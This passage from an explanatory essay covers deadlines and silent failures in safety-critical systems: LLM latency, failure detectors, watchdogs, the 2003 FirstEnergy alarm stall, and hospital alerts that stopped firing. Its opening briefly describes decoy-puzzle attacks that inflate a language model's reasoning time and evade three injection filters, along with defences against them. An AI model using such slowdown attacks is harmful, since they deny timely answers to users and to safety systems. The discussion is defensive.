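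Detecting decoy puzzles is harder. Kumar and colleagues tried three filters designed to catch malicious instructions, and none flagged the attack. Using another model to remove irrelevant text eliminated the extra reasoning when the puzzle was woven into the page, but it also removed useful facts, which roughly halved the accuracy of the answers. The extra model call also takes time.

For GateDrain, limiting the total number of cases from unidentified users cut the p99 response time for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. The system then refused 52% of legitimate cases from unidentified users, up from 3%. The small model had to answer those itself, which lowered overall accuracy from 89.7% to 85.5%.

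### Keeping an answer ready

An anytime algorithm produces a rough answer quickly and improves it until something interrupts it. For example, a route planner can find one passable route in a few milliseconds and then look for shorter ones. If the deadline arrives before the search finishes, the vehicle takes the best route found so far. The first route has to be safe, because it may be the only one found in time.

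Early-exit networks apply a similar idea to learned models. They have extra outputs partway through and stop at one of these if their confidence is high enough. This saves time on easy inputs but sets no useful limit for hard ones. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that lowered the network's confidence and removed 90% to 100% of the benefit. A designer can avoid this by setting a time limit and having the network return the latest output it has completed when time runs out. An attacker could then still make the answer worse but couldn't delay it.

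A language model is harder to interrupt because it may not have written an answer yet if it has to stop in the middle of its reasoning. A token limit can therefore turn a late decision into a missing one. The limit also needs to match the task. Of 1,455 public translation models checked in one study, 1,370 allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. A token limit restricts only the writing time, *nt*, so a system also needs a timeout that covers the wait for a processor and the network.

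Models can sometimes reason more briefly with little loss of accuracy. The CoT-Valve method adjusts a model's internal weights to control the length of its reasoning. On a set of school-level maths problems, it reduced the average from 741 to 225 tokens, and accuracy fell by less than 0.2%. If each token takes the same time, that cuts writing time by about 70%. Harder problems may need the longer reasoning, and the method makes long answers less common without ruling them out. Telling a model to be brief is even less reliable, because the model may not follow the instruction. Only software that stops the model at a set number of tokens guarantees a maximum length.

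Limits can also move the problem elsewhere. In one attack on a chain of models, the defences forced the operator to either process about 1% of the normal number of inputs or discard 96.7% of the data.

### A fast monitor and a slow model

Slow reasoning can still be worth waiting for. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 descriptions of unusual situations for an air taxi and asked whether each called for a fallback. GPT-4 identified 65% of the dangerous situations when it answered immediately and 89% when it reasoned first, while false alarms rose from 6% to 10%. They therefore paired a slow model with a fast monitor and designed the vehicle's planner to allow for the slow model's delay.

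Before a flight, the system converts descriptions of ordinary scenes into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and stores the lists. During the flight, a small model does the same conversion for the current scene up to 20 times a second and compares the result with the stored lists. If none is similar, the system raises an alarm and sends the scene to the slow model, which either dismisses the alarm or picks a fallback, such as landing in a nearby field.

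The planner makes this wait safe. It always has at least one path, and usually several, to a place where the drone can recover. After an alarm, all of these paths must begin with the same movements for *K* time steps, the longest the slow model should take to reply. The drone can follow this shared part while it waits, usually slowing down. If the reply arrives within *K* steps, the drone can still carry out whichever fallback the model chose.

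In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the chosen landing area every time. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the slow model's delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. Planning for the delay made a large difference, but all three figures rest on the assumption that the model replies within 1.5 seconds.

The response times the researchers measured on hardware were much longer. Cloud replies averaged 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4, although both models are now old. Setting *K* to the average would not be enough, since roughly half the replies would take longer. If the GPT-3.5 times followed a bell curve with the measured spread, the slowest 1% would take more than 5.1 seconds, during which a drone flying at the simulated speed of 2.5 metres per second would cover almost 13 metres.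 Real response times often include more very slow replies than a bell curve would include, and text that provokes extra reasoning could make those replies slower still.

The proof of safety doesn't cover a reply that arrives after *K* steps or never arrives, so the drone also needs a default fallback. In the hardware test, one option was to hover in a holding zone, which the drone can do until its battery runs low.

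*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that does much of the slow work before an alarm. While the robot operates normally, large models occasionally identify places it could retreat to and ways in which it could fail. When a monitor raises an alarm, a faster planner uses this information to find a path that avoids dangerous areas. The robot doesn't have to wait for a long answer in an emergency, and engineers don't have to specify every fallback by hand. But the information can be out of date when the alarm comes, for example if a crowd has gathered on the chosen landing site since the last check.

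## Setting a deadline and detecting that it has passed

A default fallback, such as sending a drone to a holding zone, works only if it starts in time. Its designer needs to know how long the system can safely go without a decision and how a monitor can detect that this time is running out.

### Working backwards from the harm

The process industries call the available time the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines this as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The definition follows the IEC 61508 standard, and IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, uses the same idea. Carmakers use the fault-tolerant time interval from ISO 26262, their safety standard for electronic systems. According to *Process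 Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), this is the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and its controller stops responding when an obstacle is 40 metres ahead. If nothing slows the car, it hits the obstacle after 2.9 seconds. The brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second, so its braking distance is

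*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) = 13.9²/(2 × 6) = 16.1 metres

The car can therefore travel another 23.9 metres at full speed, which takes 1.72 seconds, before it must start braking. If switching to a backup controller and applying the brakes take 0.4 seconds, a monitor has to detect the silence within about 1.3 seconds.

Subtracting the stopping time from the time to collision gives a safe rough estimate of how long the car can wait before braking, but it is too strict, because a braking car covers less ground each second than one at full speed. The car needs 2.3 seconds to stop, so this estimate would leave only 0.6 seconds before braking must begin.

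The budget changes quickly with speed and grip:

| Speed | Braking rate (m/s²) | Braking distance | Latest start of braking | Time left to detect silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6 | 5.8 m | 4.1 s | 3.7 s |
| 50 km/h | 6 | 16.1 m | 1.72 s | 1.3 s |
| 50 km/h | 4 | 24.1 m | 1.14 s | 0.7 s |
| 70 km/h | 6 | 31.5 m | 0.44 s | 0.04 s |

At 70 km/h, the monitor has only about 40 milliseconds. A fast timer inside the car can meet that limit, but a monitor that expects a message every 100 milliseconds can't. A car with the slower monitor has to drive more slowly or detect obstacles from further away.

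ISO 26262 calls for engineers to divide the interval into parts, but according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), it gives very little guidance on how. The end of the interval can also be unclear. If a fault makes a car drift sideways, the hazardous event might begin when a wheel crosses the lane marking, or only when another driver can no longer avoid a crash. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that engineers currently rely on subjective judgement for this. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) uses calculations of motion to quantify the interval for commercial trucks.

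In a process plant, much of the process safety time can pass before a measurement reaches the trip point, where the protection system activates. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, counts the available response time from that moment. Suppose a valve sticks open and the level in a tank rises from 60% by one percentage point a minute. The tank overflows after 40 minutes, but if the trip point is 90%, the protection system has only the last ten minutes to respond.

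Equipment also slows with age. Dearden warns in *Specifying SIF Response Time* that deposits can slow valves and temperature sensors, and that the slowing may accelerate over the years. The response must still fit within the process safety time at the end of the equipment's service period. *Interlock System Response Time*, a post on the Instrumentation Tools engineering forum, recommends completing the protective action within half the process safety time, because estimates of that time are uncertain. This limit may suit a valve that closes in seconds, but the car in the example can't stop within half of 2.9 seconds.

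Designers can't tell from the official definition how fast each piece of equipment must respond. On Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, a speaker involved in revising the standard called the definition only partly helpful for this purpose. The revisers have proposed a separate term, "maximum equipment response time".

### When waiting for more evidence pays

A monitor or controller that has 1.3 seconds doesn't have to use all of it. Acting early on weak evidence causes needless stops, and waiting uses up time. The statistician Abraham Wald published the standard method for this trade-off, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. The tester checks the evidence after each reading and stops taking readings when the evidence is strong enough, rather than fixing their number beforehand.

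The test compares how likely the readings are if there is a danger with how likely they are if there is none:

*L* = (probability of the readings if there is a danger) / (probability of the readings if there is none)

The tester acts once *L* rises above an upper limit, dismisses the danger once it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another reading. The upper limit is about (1 − β)/α and the lower limit is about β/(1 − α), where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and β is the acceptable rate of missed dangers.

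For example, suppose a sensor reports "obstacle" 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. Each "obstacle" reading multiplies *L* by 4, and each "clear" reading divides it by 4. For error rates of 1%, the limits are 99 and 1/99, so the test ends when one kind of reading outnumbers the other by four. The test takes 6.6 readings on average, or a third of a second if the sensor takes 20 readings a second. A majority vote with a fixed number of readings would need 13 to keep errors below 1%.

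These figures hold only if the readings are independent. Consecutive camera frames often share the same glare or shadow, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

Wald's limits control the error rates but don't account for the harm caused by delay. When that harm is included, another reading is worth waiting for only if it is expected to reduce the loss from a wrong decision by more than the delay adds. In the earlier case, a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, so the threshold for braking is 1%. If the probability of danger is exactly 1%, deciding immediately has an expected loss of 0.99 needless stops. One more sensor reading reduces that to 0.40, so it is worth waiting for if the delay does less harm than 0.59 needless stops.

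If the probability of danger is 10%, one more reading is worth nothing by itself, because even a "clear" result would only lower the probability to 2.7%, and the car should still brake. Two "clear" readings in a row would lower it to 0.7% and change the decision, but the chance of getting them is worth only as much as avoiding 0.18 needless stops.

Delay does little harm while the car still has plenty of room to brake, but delay past the latest moment for braking may kill someone. A controller can therefore keep collecting useful readings until shortly before that moment, and must then decide on the evidence it has. In Tempe, Uber's system suppressed braking without accounting for how much time remained, and the delay used up most of that time.

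A monitor can treat silence as evidence of failure, because the longer a system goes without sending a message, the more likely it is to have failed. How much more likely depends on how late a working system's messages can be.

### When a slow computer looks like a dead one

If messages between computers can take any length of time to arrive, a missing reply never proves that the other computer has stopped working. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that this uncertainty can prevent the computers from ever reaching a joint decision.

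Fischer and colleagues considered a group of computers that must all choose the same value, 0 or 1. For instance, three flight computers might have to agree on whether to switch to a backup. The network delivers every message, but there is no limit on how long delivery takes or how slowly a computer runs. The computers have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use timeouts. They showed that no method can then guarantee a decision if even one computer might stop without warning.

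The proof involves finding situations in which either outcome is still possible. If every set of starting votes had a fixed outcome, we could take a set that leads to 0 and change one computer's vote at a time until the set led to 1. At some step, changing one computer's vote would change the outcome. But if that computer stops before sending anything, the others can't know its vote and must decide the same way in both cases. At least one set of starting votes must therefore allow either outcome.

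Whenever the outcome is undecided, the network can deliver the next message due, perhaps after some others, and still leave the outcome undecided. Repeating this produces an endless run in which the computers never decide, even though every message arrives and no computer has stopped. The possibility that one has stopped is enough to keep the others from deciding safely.

Fischer and colleagues say that this result does not rule out solving such problems in practice, but that a solution needs either some assumption about timing or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. They also give a method that works if a majority of the computers are running at the start and none stops later.

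Control engineers usually assume a maximum delay. If a program always sends a message every 10 milliseconds and the network always delivers it within 5, more than 15 milliseconds of silence means that something has failed. This conclusion holds only if both guarantees hold, and a learned model whose running time depends on its input can't guarantee a message every 10 milliseconds without a timeout.

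In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) allowed detectors to make mistakes. Each computer keeps a list of the others it suspects have crashed, and can remove one if a message from it arrives later. A useful detector needs completeness, which means it eventually suspects every computer that crashes, and accuracy, which limits how often it suspects working ones. It needs both because a detector could be complete by always suspecting every computer, or accurate by never suspecting any, without providing any information.

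Computers can reach agreement even if the detector often wrongly suspects that some of them have failed. If a majority of the computers keep working, it is enough that at least one of them eventually stays off every working computer's list of suspects, even if the detector goes on wrongly suspecting the others. If the detector performs worse than this, the computers may never decide, but with a suitable method they will not decide on different values.

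Chandra and Toueg describe a simple way to build such a detector. Whenever a computer wrongly suspects another of having failed, it lengthens its timeout for that computer. In many real networks, this eventually stops the false alarms.

But "eventually" sets no time limit, and a car approaching an obstacle has limited time to react. After enough false alarms, the timeout could grow past 1.3 seconds. A vehicle therefore needs a fixed upper limit on the timeout and must accept some false alarms.

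False alarms can also lead to conflicting commands, because a controller that was only slow may resume after its backup has taken over. Chandra and Toueg note that Isis, an early system for building distributed programs, forced wrongly suspected processes to shut down. Similarly, a vehicle can cut the first controller's connection to the brakes and steering before the backup takes over.

### Heartbeats and watchdogs

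A heartbeat is a regular message sent only to show that the sender is working. The receiver starts a timer when each heartbeat arrives and raises an alarm if the next one does not arrive before the timeout. A crash just after a heartbeat is sent takes longest to detect, because that heartbeat must first arrive and the full timeout must then run out.

More frequent heartbeats help only up to a point. In *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (2004), Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues argue that the interval should roughly match the average time a message takes to arrive. A much longer interval delays detection, while a much shorter one adds traffic without speeding up detection much. The *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* in Apache Pekko, a current toolkit for distributed programs, defaults to one heartbeat a second. In the car travelling at 50 km/h, that would leave only 0.3 seconds of the detection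 budget after the next heartbeat was due.

A watchdog is an independent timer inside a machine that triggers a reset or a fallback unless the controller keeps restarting it. If a control program normally takes 10 milliseconds to complete a cycle, a simple watchdog might allow 20 milliseconds between restarts. The watchdog detects a program that has halted, but not one stuck in a short loop that contains the restart instruction.

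A windowed watchdog also rejects restarts that come too early. With a window of 8 to 12 milliseconds, it detects both a halted program and one stuck in a short loop that restarts the timer every millisecond. It still can't detect a program that restarts the timer at the right moments while calculating nonsense.

A question-and-answer watchdog sends the controller a number and requires the correct answer within a set time. If the controller works out the answer through several steps of the control program, skipping or corrupting one of them produces a wrong answer. The watchdog can miss these faults if a separate routine can answer without running those steps. Any watchdog also needs its own clock, because a fault in a shared clock could stop both the controller and the watchdog.

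Watchdogs and other periodic checks have to fit within the time budget. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* states that the interval between tests plus the time to reach a safe state must be shorter than the process safety time. Texas Instruments applies the same rule to one of its automotive microcontrollers (small computers on a chip). The chip's checks must run often enough for it to detect a fault and enter a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval.

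A state that is safe for the chip may not be safe for the car. If the chip shuts down at 50 km/h, something else has to brake. Restarting the chip is too slow if it takes two seconds, because braking must begin within 1.72 seconds.

### Measuring how suspicious a silence is

A fixed timeout gives only two answers, working or failed. Hayashibara and colleagues instead calculate a level of suspicion, called phi (φ), that rises as the silence continues:

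φ = −log₁₀ *P*(*t*)

Here *t* is the time since the last heartbeat, and *P*(*t*) is the probability that a working sender's next heartbeat would take longer than *t* to arrive. The detector estimates this probability from recent intervals between heartbeats, assuming that they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). About one heartbeat in ten triggers a false alarm at a threshold of 1, one in a hundred at a threshold of 2, and so on.

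Suppose heartbeats arrive every 100 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. The time between false alarms is the average interval divided by *P*(*t*).

| Threshold | Alarm after a silence of | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 ms | 1 second |
| 3 | 162 ms | 100 seconds |
| 5 | 185 ms | 2.8 hours |
| 8 | 212 ms | 116 days |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 8 makes false alarms 100,000 times rarer and delays the alarm by 50 milliseconds. That delay seems very small for a car that has 1.3 seconds to detect a silence.

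The table is too optimistic because real delays often have heavy tails, meaning very long delays are much more common than a bell curve predicts. Congestion can hold up many messages at once, and a busy computer can pause for longer than usual. Networks also lose messages, often several in a row.

Hayashibara and colleagues sent heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan for a week in 2004, aiming for one every 100 milliseconds. The average interval between arrivals was 103.9 milliseconds, but the standard deviation was 104.1 milliseconds, five times the value in the example. The network lost 0.4% of almost 6 million heartbeats, in 814 bursts. The longest burst covered 1,093 heartbeats, or about two minutes.

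In 48 of the bursts, the network lost at least 34 heartbeats in a row, so the silence lasted more than 3.5 seconds. That is over 30 standard deviations above the average, which would almost never happen under a bell curve. Neither computer failed during the week, so a monitor with a 1.3-second timeout would have raised at least 48 false alarms, about seven a day. The researchers call these conditions rather extreme, and the wiring inside a car should be far more reliable than a link between continents, so the result is more relevant to a vehicle that depends on messages from a distant control centre.

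Raising the phi detector's threshold from 8 to 12 noticeably reduced false alarms, because a single missing heartbeat no longer triggered one. But the average detection time rose sharply above a threshold of 10 or 11. Overall, the detector performed about as well as an earlier one that adds a fixed safety margin to the expected arrival time.

Adapting to the network can cause a missed deadline. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, the manual for a current data platform, explains that the detector waits longer when the network becomes slow or unreliable. If the standard deviation in the example rose from 20 to 250 milliseconds, a threshold of 8 would allow 1.5 seconds of silence, which is too long for the car. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when phi crosses its threshold or when the time budget runs out, whichever comes first.

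A system can also respond in stages as the level of suspicion rises. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a computer that distributes jobs to others. At a low threshold, it stops sending new jobs to a silent computer. At a higher one, it gives the silent computer's unfinished jobs to others, and at the highest, it removes the silent computer from its list.

The car could start to brake gently at a threshold of 5, after 185 milliseconds of silence. If it slows by 2 metres per second every second, after the usual 0.4-second delay, the time available to decide whether to brake hard grows from 1.3 to about 2.2 seconds. According to the table, a false alarm would slow the car slightly every few hours, which is much easier to accept than an emergency stop. False alarms would be more frequent with heavy-tailed delays.

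### When the heartbeat continues but the decisions stop

A heartbeat proves only that the part sending it is working. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a server whose request-handling module is stuck while its heartbeat module keeps running, so the monitor classes the server as healthy even though users get no replies. The paper uses the term "gray failure" for cases where a system's own monitor classes it as healthy but at least one user finds it unhealthy.

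The same thing can happen in a robot or car if the program makes decisions in one thread and sends heartbeats from another thread running alongside it. The decision thread might wait forever for an answer from a model while the other thread sends a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the heartbeats never stop.

Huang and colleagues, some of whom worked on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, say gray failures cause most cloud incidents. In one kind of case, a faulty driver cut a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) off from the network. Its heartbeats still reached the monitor by an internal route, so the monitor detected no fault, and the operators learned of the problem only when a customer complained.

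In another case, an Azure storage server was running out of space, but a bug hid this from the program that assigned data to servers. The program kept sending data to the server until it crashed. Restarting didn't free any space, so the server kept crashing until a monitor removed it from service. The remaining servers then had to store more data, and some failed in the same way.

Adding spare parts can make gray failures more common. Azure's network can send data around a switch that has stopped, but usually not around one that randomly loses some of the data. If a request needs replies from 20 servers and each reply passes through one of four central switches, chosen at random, the chance that a particular switch carries at least one reply is 1 − (3/4)²⁰, or 99.7%. One bad switch can therefore delay almost every request, and adding switches raises the chance that at least one is bad.

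Hardware has this problem too. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collected 101 reports of hardware that kept running but much more slowly than expected, including processors that ran at half speed because they lacked power. In a talk in *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) still attributed major breakdowns at Azure to faults of this kind.

Huang and colleagues recommend checking several signs of a system's health instead of just one. A monitor can also send test requests along the same route as real ones, although too many can overload a system that is already under strain. Huang later presented Panorama, a tool that modifies programs so that any component can report problems it encounters in others. Panorama therefore uses evidence from the components that depend on the stalled one.

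The most useful sign that a controller is working is that its decision loop keeps completing cycles. The loop can add one to a counter each time it reads its sensors, chooses an action and sends the command. Each heartbeat includes the counter, and the monitor raises an alarm if the count stops rising, even if heartbeats keep arriving. The loop itself has to update the counter, because a separate thread could keep increasing it after the loop had stopped.

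If a camera freezes, the loop may keep making decisions from the last image, so a rising counter doesn't show that the decisions use current information. Each command should therefore include the time at which the sensors recorded the data behind it, so that the monitor can reject commands based on old data. The camera itself has to record this time at capture, since a later component could put a new time on an old image. At 50 km/h, a car moves 4.2 metres in the 0.3 seconds after an image is taken, and that delay leaves less time for detection and braking.

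Even a loop that makes progress with fresh data may not reach a usable decision. The software in Tempe kept processing new data while it switched between classifications, so neither check would have raised an alarm. A monitor for such a system also has to measure how long the controller has gone without choosing an action, and start the fallback while there is still time to brake.

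## When silence is taken to mean that all is well

A monitor can catch a stalled controller because a working controller produces decisions all the time. But alarms, hospital alerts about missing blood tests and programs that flag urgent X-rays normally produce nothing. When one of these systems stops working, the people who depend on it see the same thing as on a day without problems, so they can mistake the failure for good news.

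### FirstEnergy's alarms before the 2003 blackout

FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had control-room software that sounded an alarm and posted a message when important equipment developed a problem. The operators relied heavily on it because nobody can watch everything on a power system at once, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* explains.

The last valid alarm on 14 August 2003 arrived at 14:14. FirstEnergy's later analysis suggests that the software stalled while processing one alarm, and that new data piled up behind it until the input buffers overflowed.

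| Time | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Nobody in the control room realises |
| 14:27 | A major power line trips and reconnects | No alarm; a neighbouring company phones at 14:32, and the operator dismisses the report |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and a backup takes over | IT staff receive an automatic page |
| 14:54 | The backup fails | IT staff receive another page but don't tell the operators |
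| 15:05 | A second major line touches a tree and trips | No alarm |
| 15:08 | IT staff finish restarting the main server | The alarm software is still frozen |
| 15:32 | A third line touches a tree and trips | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The line that tripped at 14:27 fails for good | No alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that the alarms aren't working | They discuss a full restart but decide it is too risky |

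The backup lasted only 13 minutes because the alarm program was still stalled when it moved there. After the restart, the startup checks showed that all the expected programs were running, so the IT staff believed they had solved the problem. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

The rest of the system still collected correct data for most of this time. If the operators had known that the alarms were down, they could have searched the screens by hand, though slowly. Instead, they used outdated information to dismiss what callers told them. They also had clues in the room when the servers failed, because the pens on many of the paper charts drew flat lines and screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59.

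The blackout spread to eight US states and Canada. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented it by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. The 88 minutes during which the alarm fault went unreported therefore mattered, because the operators could still have limited the damage.

The stalled software only partly explains the blackout. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the power industry's reliability council, attributes it to the decisions of people and organisations and does not accept "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. For example, FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, and its alarm system could not report its own failure, although such systems can be designed to.

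### Speed limits that stayed on the screen

On the Cambrian lines in Wales, trains receive their speed limits by radio and show them on a screen in the cab. In October 2017, seven temporary limits were in force, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes how trains stopped receiving these temporary limits.

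Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the computer that sends the limits to trains restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. A restart erased the temporary limits from its memory, so a second computer had to send them again. This time it did not, probably because its database was corrupted. Staff deleted the database and overwrote the logs while restoring the service, so RAIB could not confirm the corruption.

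The designers knew that the second computer was not reliable enough to do this job alone, so they required the signallers to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list before letting trains run. Every limit on the screen had a green flag, which meant that the sending computer had it. But the same part of the program both sent the limits and updated the screen. When it failed, the flags from before the restart stayed on the screen, and the button for releasing trains became active when it should have stayed locked.

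The fault did leave two signs. Green flags normally reappear one by one after a restart, but this time they all came back at once. Nobody had asked the signallers to watch for this. An error message also appeared briefly in an equipment room where nobody normally works.

Trains started running at 07:17 the next morning. The first three drivers on the affected line did not report the missing limits, although the rules required drivers to know them from weekly notices. At about 10:02, a fourth train passed through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault. Nobody was hurt, but the speed gave people at the crossing much less warning. If they could see a train 150 metres away, for example, they would have 18 seconds to get clear at 30 km/h and less than 7 seconds at 80 km/h.

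The supplier had already avoided this problem on a French high-speed line by storing temporary speed limits in memory that survives a restart. It decided the Cambrian lines did not need the same change, because the signallers were checking the screen.

### Hospital alerts that stopped appearing

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, so it kept searching for code 40.

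Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them. New patients would not have triggered it during their first year anyway, so nothing seemed to change for a year. The number of alerts then slowly fell as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013, one of the researchers tried to demonstrate the alert and it did not appear. The hospital fixed it the next day. Wright and colleagues estimate that the alert had fired 23,519 times instead of about 33,300, a shortfall of about 29%.

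The team then plotted the history of all 201 active alerts and found another failure. An alert that reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead had malfunctioned for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking, apparently by accident, without specifying which answers should count, so no child could meet them. The researchers estimate that 176,708 alerts failed to fire, about 208 a day. Far fewer children were affected, because the same alert can fire several times during one visit.

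Unwanted alerts are much easier to notice than missing ones. After a software upgrade, one alert system made many wrong recommendations, including mammograms and cholesterol tests for a two-month-old boy, and users reported the problem immediately. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) links malfunctions to alerts that doctors override. Overrides can help hospitals find alerts that appear when they shouldn't, but not alerts that fail to appear, because doctors have nothing to override.

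Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 doctors in charge of hospital information systems. Of these, 27 had experienced at least one alert malfunction, and 19 experienced them at least once a year. At 24 of the hospitals, users had reported malfunctions, while only six had found any by reviewing alert performance reports. None of the doctors was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents came from a professional mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are nationally. It may also undercount silent failures, because users rarely report a missing alert if they weren't expecting one.

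Other hospitals have had similar problems. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same patterns across organisations and software systems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases involving how a patient takes a medicine, including alerts that failed to appear. For instance, if a rule counts a skin cream as equivalent to a tablet, the system may class a patient using the cream as already treated and show no alert.

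### Complying with an alarm and relying on its silence

People can trust an alarm in two ways. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means carrying on as normal when it doesn't. The problem for the operators at FirstEnergy and the signallers on the Cambrian lines was reliance. Meyer proposed this distinction after an experiment, in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), and later developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* into a general analysis of how people respond to warnings.

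People have reason to comply less with an alarm that often sounds falsely. If it misses events, they have reason to rely less on its silence and check the original data more often, which takes up time the alarm was meant to free for other work.

How much operators should rely on an alarm's silence depends on how likely the alarm is to be working. Suppose that 1% of shifts include a dangerous event, and that a working alarm detects 95% of these events and gives no false alarms. If the alarm is certain to be working, the chance that a silent shift included a dangerous event is about 0.05%. If there is a 5% chance that the alarm has stopped working, this doubles to about 0.1%. If the alarm has certainly stopped, the chance is 1%, the same as with no alarm.

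In Meyer's experiment, students looked for a visual signal using an indicator that either gave a warning or stayed silent. They improved with practice and partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but they continued to respond to invalid warnings until the end. They found these warnings especially hard to ignore when they were integrated with other, continuously changing information. They also did not make the best use of the indicator when it was valid.

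This is limited evidence about alarms that miss events, because the task was simple and the students' response to false warnings was clearer. It does suggest that people adjust slowly even with many chances to learn. Operators may adjust even more slowly to missed events, because they can't learn that an alarm missed an event until they find out the event happened. The doctors in Boston, for example, had no easy way to find out that a thyroid reminder should have appeared.

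### Requiring an all-clear

One remedy is to have the alarm system confirm that it has checked everything and found nothing wrong. For example, it could report every five minutes that it has processed 12,000 readings and raised no alarms. People soon stop noticing routine messages, so a watchdog should signal a fault if a message doesn't arrive.

At FirstEnergy, a message like this would have revealed the stall by about 14:20, roughly 45 minutes before the line failure at 15:05. It would have had to come from the alarm program itself, as a controller's heartbeat comes from the program doing the work, because the server was running again at 15:08 while the alarms were still frozen.

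An alarm also needs a separate message for when it can't determine whether there is danger. Otherwise it may fall silent during an emergency, as the stall warning on Air France flight 447 did while the aircraft was still stalled.

The green flags on the Cambrian lines show how an all-clear can mislead people. The signallers got confirmation that the limits were in place, but it came from the part of the program that had failed. RAIB concluded that either a separate path for the confirmation or a monitor on that part of the program would have prevented the loss. The written requirements did not include separate paths, so the engineers who wrote the software probably didn't know that the signallers' check depended on having them.

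### Sending test cases through the whole chain

A test case is an input that should trigger the alarm. At FirstEnergy, the test case could have been a simulated line failure, sent every ten minutes, with a check that the alarm reached the operators' screens. The test has to cover every step from the input to the person who needs the warning, because any untested step can still fail silently.

The demonstration that exposed the fault in the thyroid alert was an accidental test of this kind. A planned test could easily have missed the fault. If the hospital had created a fictional patient before November 2009 and used the same record every day, that patient would have kept code 40 and the alert would have passed every time. To catch the fault, the hospital would have needed to create a new fictional patient for each test and prescribe the drug with a start date more than a year before the test.

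In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, pharmacists entered past prescribing errors into a test version of a children's hospital's ordering system to see whether it would respond. This shows whether the rules cover known errors, but a test version may have different settings from the live one. Wright and colleagues therefore recommend testing alerts in the live system after major upgrades and any change to the rules, including alerts that nobody meant to change. Retesting those might have caught the accidental edit to the lead alert.

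A daily test of the lead alert could have reduced the loss from 176,708 alerts to a few hundred. Tests must not trigger real responses, such as sending a fire crew to a simulated fire, but they should follow the same route as a real alarm for as long as possible.

On the Cambrian lines, staff restored the service by re-entering the limits and running a test train slowly while its driver checked the cab screen. For a time, the control centre required this after every restart. It later replaced the test train with a second restart, after which staff use a separate data logger to confirm that the limits have loaded. Maintenance staff also check every day that trains are receiving them. According to a letter by Stewart (2024) in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, RAIB recommended a technical solution that would spare signallers the check, and the rail regulator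 has since closed that recommendation.

### Showing how old the data are

A screen can also show when each piece of information was last confirmed. If the Cambrian flags had shown when the sending computer last confirmed them, the time would have been from before the restart. The signallers would then have had a reason not to release the trains at 23:19.

The display should also make old data look different, for example by turning a flag grey if no confirmation has arrived for 30 seconds, because few people compare timestamps while they are busy. At FirstEnergy, the flat lines on the charts were visible to everyone in the room, but there is no sign that anyone noticed or reported them. A flat line is also hard to interpret, since some readings do stay the same for long periods.

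Timestamps can't reveal every fault. When the thyroid alert failed at the Boston hospital, the records were up to date, and the error was in the rule that read them.

### Counting the alerts

A hospital or control room can also check whether an alert is firing as often as usual. If a working alert fires independently at an average rate *r*, the probability of no alerts during a time *t* is

*P* = exp(−*rt*)

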